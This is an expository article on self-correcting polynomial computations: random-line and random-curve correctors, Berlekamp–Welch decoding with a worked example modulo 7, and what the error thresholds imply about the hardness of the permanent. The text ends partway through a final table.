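# How many wrong answers a polynomial self-corrector can tolerate

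## What does a self-corrector do, and what is its error rate?

A self-corrector is a procedure for getting reliable values of a function f from a *solver*, which is a program, person or model that computes f but is sometimes wrong. The solver is right on most inputs, but nobody knows which ones. If we ask it for f(x) directly, x may be one of the inputs it gets wrong, and a fixed program will give the same wrong value if we ask again. A self-corrector instead queries the solver at several other inputs, which it picks at random, and computes f(x) from the answers without looking inside the solver.

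Self-correctors grew out of research on program testing around 1990. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, paired the self-corrector with a self-tester, a routine that estimates how often a program errs on random inputs. According to *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), the motive was dissatisfaction with the alternatives. A formal proof of correctness is nearly always more complicated than the program and doesn't protect against faulty hardware. Comparing the program with a second program fails when both programmers made the same mistake. The self-tester rejects programs that err too often, and the self-corrector repairs the others. The same pair works for every program that is supposed to compute f.

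The *error rate* η is the fraction of inputs on which the solver is wrong, with all inputs equally likely unless stated otherwise. *Agreement*, ρ, is the fraction of inputs on which the solver matches a given function, so ρ = 1 − η for the correct function f. A solver with small η has average-case correctness, meaning it is right on most inputs. A self-corrector turns this into worst-case correctness, meaning it is right on every input, up to a small chance of failure. In Warmbrand's formal definition, a corrector for error rate ε must return f(x) with probability at least 1 − β for every x and every solver with η ≤ ε, where the user can set β as low as they like. The probability is over the corrector's own coin flips, and x can be an input on which the solver is always wrong.

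η must be measured on uniformly random inputs, because the corrector's queries are uniformly random. A solver may do well on the inputs people usually send it but badly on uniformly random ones, and then the guarantee does not apply.

Correction is possible because of a property of the function called *random self-reducibility*, meaning that its value at x can be computed from its values at inputs that each look random. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, state it as two conditions on a procedure that turns x and some coin flips into queries y₁, …, y_k. First, for at least three quarters of the possible coin flips, f(x) must be computable from x, the coin flips and the values f(y₁), …, f(y_k). Second, the distribution of each query may depend on x only through its length. If that distribution is uniform, each query lands on a bad input with probability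 exactly η, whatever x is. An adversary who knows x and chooses where the solver's errors go cannot raise that probability, provided the errors are fixed before the coin flips. The second condition applies to each query separately, so the queries taken together may well reveal x.

Many functions probably lack the property, so self-correction is used for functions with algebraic structure. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a random self-reduction that makes all its queries in one pass, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, collapses to its third level.

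### Linear functions: two calls and a subtraction

A function is linear if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Examples include multiplication by a constant modulo some number and the parity of a fixed subset of the bits of a string. To compute f(x), Blum and colleagues' corrector for such functions draws a random r, queries the solver at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If both answers are right, the result is f(x) by linearity.

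Suppose f(x) = 3x modulo 7 and we want f(5), which is 15 modulo 7, or 1. With r = 4, the first query is 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7, and a correct solver returns 6. The second query is 4, and the correct answer is 12 modulo 7, or 5. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 6 − 5 = 1, which is f(5).

The query r is chosen uniformly at random, and x + r is also uniformly random because for each possible value y exactly one choice of r gives x + r = y. Each call therefore fails with probability η. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so a run of the corrector goes wrong with probability at most 2η. This bound holds even though the two calls are not independent, since x and the first query determine the second. In MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, the error rate is 1/8,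 so each run fails with probability at most 1/4. In Warmbrand's example, the corresponding figures are 1/5 and 2/5.

Runs with fresh values of r are independent, so if each run is right with probability above one half, the most common answer over many runs is almost certainly right. This requires 2η < 1/2, that is, η < 1/4. By a standard tail bound, which Feigenbaum and Fortnow also use, the majority of N runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−2N(1/2 − 2η)²). Getting this below one in a million takes 111 runs at an error rate of 1/8, about 690 at 1/5, and more than 17,000 at 24%. At 25% the exponent is zero, so the bound equals 1 and guarantees nothing for any number of runs.

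Multiplication modulo R is a less simple function, and its corrector needs four calls. The product xy is linear in x and in y separately, so the corrector splits both at random, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds up the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. With four calls, the failure probability is at most 4η. Warmbrand gives this corrector for an error rate of 1/16, half the rate in the MIT notes, with the same failure probability of 1/4 per run.

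### Polynomials: interpolation on a random line

Polynomials generalize both examples. The setting is a *finite field* of size q, a set of q numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division; arithmetic modulo a prime q is the standard case. A polynomial p in m variables has *degree* d if d is the largest total power of the variables in any term, so u²v + v has degree 3. The corrector wants p(x), where x is now a list of m field elements. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, credits the method to Beaver and Feigenbaum:

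1. Draw a random direction y, also a list of m field elements, and consider the line of points x + ty, where t runs over the field. The point at t = 0 is x.
2. Query the solver at d + 1 points of the line with t different from 0.
3. Find the one polynomial in t of degree at most d that passes through the d + 1 answers, and output its value at t = 0.

Along the line, p is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so its values at any d + 1 points determine it. If all the answers are right, the output is therefore p(x). Each query is uniformly random, because x + ty is uniformly random when y is and t ≠ 0. The field needs at least d + 2 elements to provide d + 1 nonzero values of t.

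For example, let p(u, v) = uv + 3 modulo 11, which has degree d = 2, and let x = (2, 5), so that p(x) is 13, or 2 modulo 11. If the random direction is (1, 4), the points at t = 1, 2, 3 are (3, 9), (4, 2) and (5, 6), and the correct values there are 8, 0 and 0. The formula for interpolating from these three values of t back to t = 0 is always three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here it gives 24, which is 2 modulo 11 and matches p(x).

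Now suppose the solver returns 1 instead of 0 at the second point. The output becomes 21, or 10 modulo 11. The corrector cannot detect the error, because any three values fit some polynomial of degree at most 2. In general, the output is a weighted sum of the d + 1 answers with nonzero weights, so a single wrong answer always makes the output wrong.

All d + 1 answers therefore have to be right, and by the union bound the chance that at least one is wrong is at most (d + 1)η. Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, asks for a success probability of two thirds per run, which holds when

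η ≤ 1/(3(d + 1)).

The bound 1/(3(d + 1)) is about 17% for d = 1, 3% for d = 10, and 0.3% for d = 100. The 3 is chosen for convenience. A majority vote needs only slightly more than half the runs to succeed, so it works for any η below 1/(2(d + 1)). For d = 100 this limit is still just under 0.5%, because the factor d + 1 remains.

The union bound is a little too pessimistic here. If the errors are scattered over the inputs independently at random, the chance that all 101 queries return correct answers is (1 − η)^101. At η = 1% this is 36%, while the union bound guarantees nothing. But 36% is still short of a majority, and at η = 10% the chance is about one in 40,000. The weakness is in the method, which needs all 101 answers to be correct.

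According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum wanted to let a weak computer use powerful ones without revealing its private input x, and their scheme sends each query to a separate machine, which learns nothing about x except its length. Lipton later used the same construction to test programs. He was also the first to state it in terms of polynomials, and he pointed out that it applies to the permanent.

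### The permanent

The *permanent* of an n × n matrix is a sum of products. Each product multiplies n entries, one from each row and no two from the same column, and the sum includes every such choice of entries. The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs, and it is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, e), it equals ae + bc.

The permanent resembles the determinant but is far harder to compute. When the entries are all 0 or 1, it counts the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph, which are the ways of pairing off two groups of n when only some pairs are allowed. Counting these matchings is complete for #P, the class of problems where the task is to count the solutions to an NP problem rather than decide whether one exists. An efficient method for counting perfect matchings would therefore give an efficient method for every problem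 in #P.

The line corrector applies directly to the permanent. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix X, draw a random matrix Y, ask the solver for the permanents of X + tY at n + 1 nonzero values of t, and interpolate to t = 0. Zhao's notes show that, over a field with at least n + 2 elements, an efficient algorithm that is right on more than a 1 − 1/(3n + 3) fraction of matrices would yield an efficient randomized algorithm for all of them. So if the permanent is hard for some matrices, no efficient algorithm can be right on that large a fraction. This link between worst-case and average-case hardness is unusual. Nobody has established one for NP as a whole, and there are proofs that several natural kinds of reduction cannot do so (Bogdanov and Trevisan, *Average-Case Complexity*, 2008).

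For 100 × 100 matrices, though, the theorem covers only solvers that err on less than about 0.3% of inputs. It doesn't show whether it is easy to be right on 99% or 90% of matrices.

### How far apart two polynomials are

Whether a corrector could do better depends on how often two different polynomials can agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field of size q agree on at most a d/q fraction of inputs. With one variable, this is because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots among the q field elements.

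The same bound holds for any number of variables, where it is called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. When d < q, we can again prove it using lines. Let g be the difference of the two polynomials and k its degree. Since k < q, there is a direction y at which the degree-k terms of g have a nonzero sum. The lines in direction y partition the input space, and on each of them g is a polynomial in t whose t^k coefficient is that sum. So g is zero on at most k of the q points on each line, and therefore on at most a d/q fraction of all inputs.

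The *distance* of a class of functions is the smallest fraction of inputs on which two different members disagree. For polynomials of degree d, it is at least 1 − d/q. With d = 100 and the prime q = 10,007, any two different polynomials disagree on at least 99% of inputs.

A tolerance of 0.3% looks very low next to that figure. Suppose a solver for such a polynomial p is wrong on 30% of inputs, so it agrees with p on 70%. Any other polynomial equals p on at most 1% of inputs, so even if it matches every wrong answer, it agrees with the solver on at most 31%. The full table of the solver's answers therefore still determines p uniquely. The same reasoning works up to an error rate of half the distance, here 49.5%, past which two polynomials can fit the answers equally well. At a 30% error rate with errors scattered at random, though, interpolation would get 101 correct answers only about twice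 in 10¹⁶ runs.

Linear functions on bit strings have no such gap. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so half the distance is 1/4. The two-call corrector already works for every error rate below 1/4.

*The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2010) lists improvements in self-correction for the permanent. Lipton's argument needs a solver that is right on a 1 − 1/(3n) fraction of matrices. Later arguments need slightly more than 3/4, then slightly more than 1/2, and finally only one over some polynomial in n. All of them query the solver along a line or a curve through X, but they differ in how they recover a polynomial from the solver's answers.

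## How does Berlekamp–Welch decoding recover a polynomial from partly wrong values?

The line corrector queries only the d + 1 points that interpolation needs, so it cannot detect a wrong answer. With more points, a few wrong answers can be detected, because no polynomial of degree d passes through all the values. Berlekamp–Welch decoding is an efficient way to work out which values to discard.

The decoder is given m different points x₁, …, x_m in a finite field and a value yᵢ for each (m now counts points, not variables). Some polynomial p in one variable, of degree at most d, satisfies yᵢ = p(xᵢ) at all but at most e of the points, and the task is to find it. In self-correction, the points are positions on a line or curve through the input, and the yᵢ are the solver's answers there. The same problem arises in decoding *Reed–Solomon codes*, which are used in CDs and QR codes. A sender transmits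 a polynomial's values at m points, and noise alters some of them.

### When the answer is unique

Suppose two polynomials of degree at most d each match more than (m + d)/2 of the values. Together they have more than m + d matches spread over only m points, so at more than d points both match the data and therefore each other. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so the two must be the same. The answer is therefore unique whenever the number of right values, m − e, satisfies

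m − e > (m + d)/2, or equivalently 2e < m − d.

Two different polynomials disagree on at least m − d of the m points, so the condition keeps the number of errors below half this distance. Sudan (2025), in *Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory*, traces this argument to Hamming's paper introducing error-correcting codes, where it applies to every code. Exactly (m + d)/2 right values are not enough. For example, with five points and d = 1, two lines that cross at one of the points can each match three of the five values, so the values do not determine which line is correct.

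Under this condition, tolerating e errors requires at least d + 1 + 2e queries. Interpolation alone requires d + 1, and each tolerated error adds two more. With d = 100, querying 200 points allows 49 errors (24.5%), 1,000 points allow 449 (44.9%) and 10,000 points allow 4,949 (49.5%).

Although p is unique, we still need a way to find it. The obvious method is to delete each possible set of e points and check whether the remaining values lie on a polynomial of degree at most d. As Lin notes in *Low Degree Polynomial Recovery*, this means trying "m choose e" combinations. For 100 points, degree 39 and 30 errors, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ combinations. We could also interpolate from d + 1 points chosen at random, compare the result with the whole list, and repeat until one fits. This is fast for small d, but impractical for d = 100 and a 30% error rate, because almost every attempt includes a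 wrong value.

### The error locator

Berlekamp–Welch decoding avoids the search by describing the unknown error positions with a polynomial. The *error locator* E(x) is the product of the factors (x − xᵢ) over all points where yᵢ is wrong, so its roots are exactly those points. Then at every point on the list, right or wrong,

yᵢE(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ)E(xᵢ).

At a right point yᵢ equals p(xᵢ), and at a wrong one both sides are zero.

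We know neither E nor p. If we knew E, we could drop its roots from the list and interpolate from the rest. If we treat the coefficients of both as unknowns, the right-hand side contains products of unknowns, so the equations are quadratic. Solving systems of quadratic equations is NP-hard in general, as Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2013) point out in *Efficient Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes*.

The way out is to give the product its own name, N(x) = E(x)p(x), and to treat the coefficients of N as new unknowns, ignoring for the moment that N is supposed to be a multiple of E. The equations are then linear. The algorithm has four steps:

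1. Let e be the largest whole number below (m − d)/2. The true number of errors may be smaller, and there is no need to know it.
2. Find a polynomial E of degree e with leading coefficient 1, and a polynomial N of degree at most e + d, such that N(xᵢ) = yᵢE(xᵢ) for every i. If there are none, report failure.
3. Divide N by E. If the division leaves a remainder, report failure.
4. Compare the quotient with the data. If it differs from more than e of the values, report failure. Otherwise return it.

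### Why the quotient is p

The equations have a solution whenever at most e values are wrong. One solution consists of the true error locator, multiplied by a power of x if needed to raise its degree to e, and the product N of the resulting polynomial with p. This pair has the right degrees and satisfies every equation.

Solving the equations may produce a different pair, so the proof has to cover every solution. *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (Kumar and Ron-Zewi, 2026) does this by counting roots. For any solution, N(x) − E(x)p(x) has degree at most e + d. It is zero at every right point, because N(xᵢ) = yᵢE(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ)E(xᵢ). There are at least m − e right points, which is more than e + d because 2e < m − d. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so N − Ep is zero everywhere, and dividing N by E gives p.

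Every wrong point is therefore a root of E in every solution. At a wrong point, p(xᵢ)E(xᵢ) = yᵢE(xᵢ) but p(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, so E(xᵢ) = 0. If exactly e values are wrong, these are all the roots of E, and the solution is unique. If fewer are wrong, E has an extra factor, which can be any polynomial of the remaining degree with leading coefficient 1. The equations then have several solutions, but the extra factor cancels in the division.

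Guruswami and colleagues instead compare two solutions directly. The polynomial N₁E₂ − N₂E₁ has degree at most 2e + d, which is less than m. It is zero at all m points, since both products there equal yᵢE₁(xᵢ)E₂(xᵢ). So it is the zero polynomial, and N₁/E₁ = N₂/E₂. This proof doesn't use p or the promise that at most e values are wrong, so all solutions give the same ratio even when more than e values are wrong, though the ratio need not be a polynomial.

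The system has m linear equations in 2e + d + 1 ≤ m unknowns. Gaussian elimination solves it in about m³ steps, and the division takes no longer. For the 100 points above, that is about a million steps instead of 10²⁵ combinations.

### An example modulo 7

Let p(x) = 2x + 3 modulo 7, and suppose we query the solver at x = 1, …, 6. The true values are 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1. The solver returns 3 instead of 0 at x = 2, and 0 instead of 6 at x = 5, so the decoder receives 5, 3, 2, 4, 0, 1. With m = 6 and d = 1, the uniqueness condition requires more than 3.5 right values. Four are right and two are wrong, so the condition holds and e = 2.

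Plain interpolation from two of these points would give the right line for only 6 of the 15 possible pairs.

The decoder looks for E(x) = x² + ax + b and a cubic N with N(xᵢ) = yᵢE(xᵢ). Modulo 7, the right-hand sides at x = 1, …, 6 are

Suppose the values received at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 5, 3, 2, 4, 0 and 1, two of them are wrong, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. Let E(x) = x² + ax + b be the polynomial that is zero at the two points with wrong values. Multiplying each received value by E(x) at the same point gives 5 + 5a + 5b, 5 + 6a + 3b, 4 + 6a + 2b, 1 + 2a + 4b, 0, and 1 + 6a + b.

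These must be the values of a polynomial of degree at most 3. Any five consecutive values z₁, …, z₅ of such a polynomial satisfy z₁ − 4z₂ + 6z₃ − 4z₄ + z₅ = 0. This gives 5 + 2a + 3b = 0 for points 1 to 5 and 3 + 6b = 0 for points 2 to 6. The second equation gives b = 3, and the first then gives a = 0. So E(x) = x² + 3, and interpolating the cubic gives N(x) = 2x³ + 3x² + 6x + 2. The last two columns of the table show that all six equations hold.

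| x | True value | Answer y | E(x) | y · E(x) | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

E is zero at 2 and 5, the two points with wrong answers, because (x − 2)(x − 5) = x² − 7x + 10, which is x² + 3 modulo 7. Dividing N by E gives 2x + 3 with no remainder. A self-corrector needs only the value at 0, which is p(0) = N(0)/E(0) = 2/3. Modulo 7, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, so the result is 10, which equals 3. This shortcut fails if E has an extra factor of x, because N(0) and E(0) are then both zero. Dividing the polynomials first avoids the problem.

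MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Berlekamp-Welch Algorithm* gives a geometric picture of the method. The equation N(x) − yE(x) = 0 defines a curve through all the data points. Here the left side factors into −(x − 2)(x − 5)(y − 2x − 3), so the curve consists of the graph of p and a vertical line at each error. List decoding starts from the same picture but allows curves with higher powers of y.

### When too many values are wrong

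The user of a decoder usually cannot check beforehand that at most e values are wrong. Suppose the solver in the example also answers 0 at x = 4, so three of the six answers are wrong. The equations still have a solution, E(x) = x² + 1 and N(x) = 4x³ + 4x² + 2. Dividing N by E leaves the remainder 3x + 5, so the decoder reports failure. A program that skipped the division and computed N(0)/E(0) would return the wrong value 2 without warning.

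Comparing the output with the data prevents this. By the uniqueness argument, at most one polynomial of degree at most d matches more than (m + d)/2 of the values, so at most one can pass the comparison. When E has degree exactly e and divides N without remainder, the quotient g always passes. Since N = Eg, E(xᵢ)(g(xᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0 at every point, so g can miss the data only at the roots of E, of which there are at most e. The comparison is still useful in this case because it takes little computation and also catches mistakes in the program.

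Solving the equations may not reveal that too many values are wrong. In Kumar and Ron-Zewi's version, E may have any degree up to e and any leading coefficient, and m − d is odd, so e can equal (m − d − 1)/2. This gives m equations with zero constant terms in m + 1 unknowns, so there is always a nonzero solution, even if every value on the list is random. The quotient may also have too high a degree, so the last step checks both its degree and its agreement with the data.

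The decoder can also return the wrong polynomial. Suppose the third wrong answer, at x = 4, is 1 instead of 0. The line 6x + 5 has the values 3, 2, 1, 0 at x = 2, 3, 4, 5, so it now matches four of the six answers, while the true p matches three. The decoder returns 6x + 5, which passes the comparison and gives 5 as the value at 0. No decoder could do better from these six answers alone, because the wrong polynomial fits them better than the right one. For each of the other five wrong answers possible at x = 4, no line matches four values and the decoder reports failure.

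McEliece and Swanson (1986), in *On the decoder error probability for Reed-Solomon codes*, call the two outcomes "decoder failure", when the decoder finds no codeword, and "decoder error", when it finds the wrong one. They proved that for codes with q − 1 points over a field of size q that correct t errors, the probability of a decoder error is less than 1/t! if more than t errors occur. The example is such a code with t = 2, so the bound is one half. With t = 10, it is below one in 3.6 million.

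Such errors are rare because few lists of values lie close to any polynomial. The example has 7⁶ = 117,649 possible lists of six values and 49 polynomials of degree at most 1. For each polynomial, 577 lists differ from its values in at most two places, and no list is that close to two polynomials. The decoder therefore returns a polynomial for 49 × 577 = 28,273 lists, or 24% of the total, and reports failure on the rest. For larger t, this share shrinks roughly as 1/t!.

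McEliece and Swanson's bound applies only to random errors, because someone who chooses the errors can pick a second polynomial and change just enough answers to match it.

### Where the algorithm comes from

Peterson devised the first efficient decoder for Reed–Solomon codes in 1960. According to Guruswami and colleagues, it predates the convention of equating efficiency with polynomial time and takes about m³ steps. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm reduced this to about m², and current methods need only m times a power of log m.

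Conventional decoders first computed syndromes, which are power sums of the error locations. The decoder in Welch and Berlekamp's patent *Error correction for algebraic block codes*, granted in 1986, instead finds the error locations and the corrections directly from a ratio of two polynomials. It corrects any t errors as long as 2t is less than the distance of the code, which is the same condition as 2e < m − d. They built it for data streams, including a system that read magnetic tape with 34 tracks. The textbook version with E and N follows a description by Gemmell and Sudan, whose *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials* (1992) applied the method to self-correction.

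## How do random lines tolerate a quarter of wrong answers and random curves almost half?

Plain interpolation fails if a single answer on the line is wrong, but Berlekamp–Welch decoding works as long as slightly more than half are right. In *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991), Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues combined the random line with this decoding, which raised the tolerable error rate from about 1/(2d) to nearly 1/4 for any degree d much smaller than the field size. A year later, Gemmell and Sudan replaced the line with a random curve and raised the rate to nearly 1/2.

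### Decoding on a random line

The corrector queries the solver at m points x + tY of a random line, runs Berlekamp–Welch on the answers and outputs the decoded polynomial's value at t = 0. Decoding needs more than (m + d)/2 correct answers, so the fraction of wrong answers must be below (1 − d/m)/2, which is almost one half when m is much larger than d.

Each query is uniformly random, so on average a fraction η of the answers on a line is wrong. Some lines are worse than average, and *Markov's inequality* limits how many. It holds for any quantity that is never negative: the probability that the quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. If more than 40% of lines had at least half their answers wrong, for example, those lines alone would bring the average error above 20%. Applied to the level at which decoding can fail, the inequality gives

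probability of failure on a line ≤ 2η/(1 − d/m).

When η < (1 − d/m)/4, most random lines give the right value, so a majority vote over many of them almost certainly does too. If the corrector queries the whole line, 1 − d/m is close to the distance, so the method tolerates a fraction of wrong answers up to about a quarter of the distance.

Aaronson and Arkhipov work this out for the permanent of an n × n matrix, where d = n. Let the error rate be η = 1/4 − δ, so δ is its distance below the limit. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (1/4 − δ)/(1/2 − δ) of lines have more than a 1/2 − δ fraction of wrong answers. The other lines make up at least 1/(2 − 4δ) of the total, which is more than 1/2 + δ. Each of them has at least (1/2 + δ)m right answers, which is more than (m + n)/2 once m is larger than n/(2δ). A field with about n/δ elements provides enough points. A single line gives the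 right value with probability only slightly above 1/2, so the vote needs on the order of 1/δ² lines.

A solver for the permanent of 10 × 10 matrices that is wrong on 20% of inputs gives an average of 200 wrong answers when queried at 1,000 points on a random line. Decoding tolerates up to 494, so a line fails with probability at most 200/495, or about 40%. By the tail bound used for linear functions, a majority vote over 751 lines is wrong with probability below one in a million. Plain interpolation for the same permanent works only up to an error rate of 4.5%. For the example with d = 100 and q = 10,007, decoding raises the limit from just under 0.5% to about 24.7%.

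Kumar and Ron-Zewi present a version that tolerates errors up to only an eighth of the distance. Markov's inequality then guarantees that a single line succeeds with probability at least 3/4, so a vote among a few lines is enough. They note that this argument works only up to a quarter of the distance, because beyond that Markov's inequality no longer guarantees that most lines are good.

### Errors concentrated on some lines

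The correct polynomial p is unique as long as the fraction of wrong answers is below half the distance, which is twice the fraction the line corrector tolerates. A sharper inequality would not close this gap, because an adversary can arrange the errors so that the line corrector fails when just over a quarter of the answers are wrong.

Apart from x itself, every input lies on exactly one line through x. An adversary who wants a wrong answer at x can therefore plan the errors line by line. Suppose the corrector queries all m = q − 1 other points on the line it draws. The adversary proceeds as follows:

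1. Choose slightly more than half of the lines through x, and leave the solver correct on the rest.
2. On each chosen line, pick a polynomial g of degree d that equals p at d of the queried points but has the value p(x) + 1 at t = 0. One way is to add to p the product of the factors (1 − t/tᵢ), where the tᵢ are the d points.
3. At slightly more than half of the remaining m − d points, make the solver return g's values.

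On a chosen line, g matches the answers at the d shared points and at more than (m − d)/2 others, for a total of more than (m + d)/2. The decoder therefore returns g, and the corrector outputs p(x) + 1. This happens on most lines, so more runs make the majority vote more likely to give the wrong value. The overall error rate is barely above (1 − d/m)/4.

The adversary needs to corrupt only about half of each chosen line. Corrupting the rest would double the error rate without ruining any more lines. Errors scattered independently at random do much less harm, because nearly every long line then has an error fraction close to η, so the line corrector tolerates an error rate of almost half the distance.

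Wrong answers can concentrate on some of the lines through a fixed x because the points on each line depend on each other. The point at t₁ determines Y, and Y determines every other point. Kumar and Ron-Zewi point out that if x were random too, any two points on the line would be independent. The adversary can therefore ruin the lines through some inputs but not through most. A self-corrector has to work at every input, though, so it needs another source of randomness.

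### Random curves

Gemmell and Sudan's corrector draws two independent, uniformly random lists of field elements, Y and Z, and queries the solver along the curve

C(t) = x + tY + t²Z.

The curve passes through x at t = 0. To see that any two other points on it are independent, take two different nonzero values t₁ and t₂ and any two inputs u and v. The curve passes through u at t₁ and through v at t₂ exactly when

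t₁Y + t₁²Z = u − x and t₂Y + t₂²Z = v − x.

For each coordinate, these are two linear equations in two unknowns, with determinant t₁t₂(t₂ − t₁), which is nonzero because t₁ and t₂ are nonzero and different. So for any given u and v, exactly one choice of Y and Z sends the curve through both. Since all choices of Y and Z are equally likely, all pairs (u, v) are too. Each point is therefore uniformly random, and knowing one gives no information about a second, a property called *pairwise independence*. Three points are not independent, because two already determine Y and Z and hence the whole curve.

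The extra randomness raises the degree. Along the curve, each variable of p becomes a quadratic polynomial in t, so a term of total power d becomes a polynomial of degree up to 2d. Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Lecture 16*, state the general rule: on a curve of degree k, a polynomial of degree d becomes one of degree at most kd. For example, take p(u, v) = uv + 3 modulo 11 at x = (2, 5), with Y = (1, 4) and Z = (3, 1). Along the curve, p is

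(2 + t + 3t²)(5 + 4t + t²) + 3 = 3t⁴ + 2t³ + 10t² + 2t + 2.

Restricted to the curve, p has degree 4 in t instead of 2, and its value at t = 0 is still p(x) = 2. For degree 2d, Berlekamp–Welch needs more than (m + 2d)/2 = m/2 + d right answers.

### Chebyshev's inequality

Pairwise independence allows a stronger bound than Markov's on how far a curve's errors can stray from the average. Count 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Each count has variance η(1 − η), where the variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. For pairwise independent quantities, the variances add, so the total number of wrong answers has variance mη(1 − η). Markov's inequality applied to the squared deviation then gives *Chebyshev's inequality*. In the form that *Efficient Multi-Point Local Decoding of Reed-Muller Codes via Interleaved Codex* (2016) uses, the number of wrong answers differs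 from mη by A or more with probability at most

mη(1 − η)/A².

Now let η = 1/2 − δ. On average (1/2 + δ)m answers are right, and decoding needs more than m/2 + d. Decoding fails only if the number of right answers falls at least δm − d below its average, so for δm > d

probability of failure on a curve ≤ m(1/4 − δ²)/(δm − d)².

For large m this is roughly 1/(4δ²m), which goes to zero as m grows. The corrector can therefore tolerate any fixed error rate below 1/2 if the field is large enough. The adversary's trick fails here because no placement of errors fixed in advance can give many curves an error rate much above average.

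Yekhanin's *Locally Decodable Codes* states the result for a corrector that queries all q − 1 points of the curve other than x. If d is at most σ(q − 1) − 1, the corrector tolerates any error rate below 1/2 − σ, and its failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/q. With d = 100 and q = 10,007, the error rate must be below about 49%, compared with 49.5% for half the distance. At an error rate of 30%, a single random curve fails with probability at most 0.06%.

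### The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix

Suppose a solver for the permanent of 10 × 10 matrices, modulo a prime above 1,000, is wrong on 45% of inputs. Here d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The corrector queries the solver at m = 1,000 points on a random curve:

- On average 550 answers are right.
- The permanent has degree at most 20 along the curve, so decoding needs more than (1,000 + 20)/2 = 510 right answers.
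- The variance is 1,000 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 247.5.
- Decoding fails only if the count of right answers is at least 40 below average, which has probability at most 247.5/40² ≈ 0.155.

A curve therefore gives the right permanent at least 84% of the time. A majority vote over 58 curves, or 58,000 queries, brings the failure probability below one in a million. One long curve would need about 99 million queries for the same guarantee, because Chebyshev's bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, while the vote's failure probability shrinks exponentially with the number of curves.

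The bound of 0.155 covers the worst possible arrangement of errors. If the errors were independent, the number of right answers would be roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 16, and a curve would fail only about 0.6% of the time. A line would fail slightly less often, since it needs only 506 right answers instead of 511, so the curve's higher degree helps only when the errors may be badly placed.

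### Queries and field size near one half

As the error rate approaches 1/2, the corrector must query more points on the curve. The table gives roughly how many queries are enough for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee that it succeeds with probability at least 3/4.

| Error rate | δ | Queries, d = 10 | Queries, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 260 | 1,360 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 740 | 3,110 |
| 49% | 0.01 | 11,900 | 26,200 |
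| 49.9% | 0.001 | 1.02 million | 1.19 million |

The number of queries, m, has to be large enough that the average surplus of right answers, δm, exceeds both d and the chance variation in the count, which is on the order of √m. The first requirement takes more than d/δ queries, and the second takes a multiple of 1/δ². Setting m to the larger of 2d/δ and 4/δ² satisfies both. When δ is small, the second requirement needs more queries than the first, so the degree hardly matters and cutting δ by a factor of ten multiplies the queries by about a hundred.

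The field must have more than m elements, since each query needs its own nonzero t. The problem often fixes the field, which can limit the number of queries. For the permanent of 10 × 10 matrices modulo 101, a curve has only 100 points to query, and decoding needs more than 60 right answers. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a success probability above one half only up to an error rate of about 33%, compared with 22.5% for the line corrector over the same field.

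When the degree d is a large share of the field size q, doubling the degree lowers the limit on wrong answers by more than pairwise independence raises it. Ignoring chance variation, the curve corrector's limit is 1/2 − d/q and the line corrector's is (1 − d/q)/4. Both limits are 1/6 at d = q/3, and at higher degrees the line corrector tolerates more wrong answers. Kumar and Ron-Zewi describe the curve's limit as roughly the distance minus 1/2, which is close to half the distance only when the distance is close to 1.

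A two-stage corrector avoids this loss but makes about q² queries instead of q. An adversary cannot put too many errors on the lines through most inputs, so if the field is large, decoding on lines gives the right value at nearly every input for any error rate a little below half the distance. The first stage uses this decoding to turn the original solver into one with a very low error rate. The second stage draws a line through x and queries the improved solver for the values on it. The degree stays at d in both stages. Kumar and Ron-Zewi combine two correctors in this way for list decoding, and the same composition works when each line has a unique answer.

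Adding terms t³V and t⁴W to the curve, with random V and W, makes any four points independent, which permits a bound based on the fourth power of the deviation. It also raises the polynomial's degree along the curve to 4d. For the 10 × 10 permanent at a 45% error rate, these terms raise the bound on failure from 15.5% to about 23% with 1,000 queries, but lower it from about 1% to 0.035% with 10,000.

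### What the thresholds imply for the permanent

Tolerating more errors extends the range of success rates at which the permanent is provably hard. The table gives the method behind each of the four stages that Aaronson and Arkhipov list. The last is from *On the hardness of permanent* by Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar (1999).

| Success rate on random matrices | Method | Path through the input | Source |
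|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/(3n) | Interpolation | Line | Lipton |
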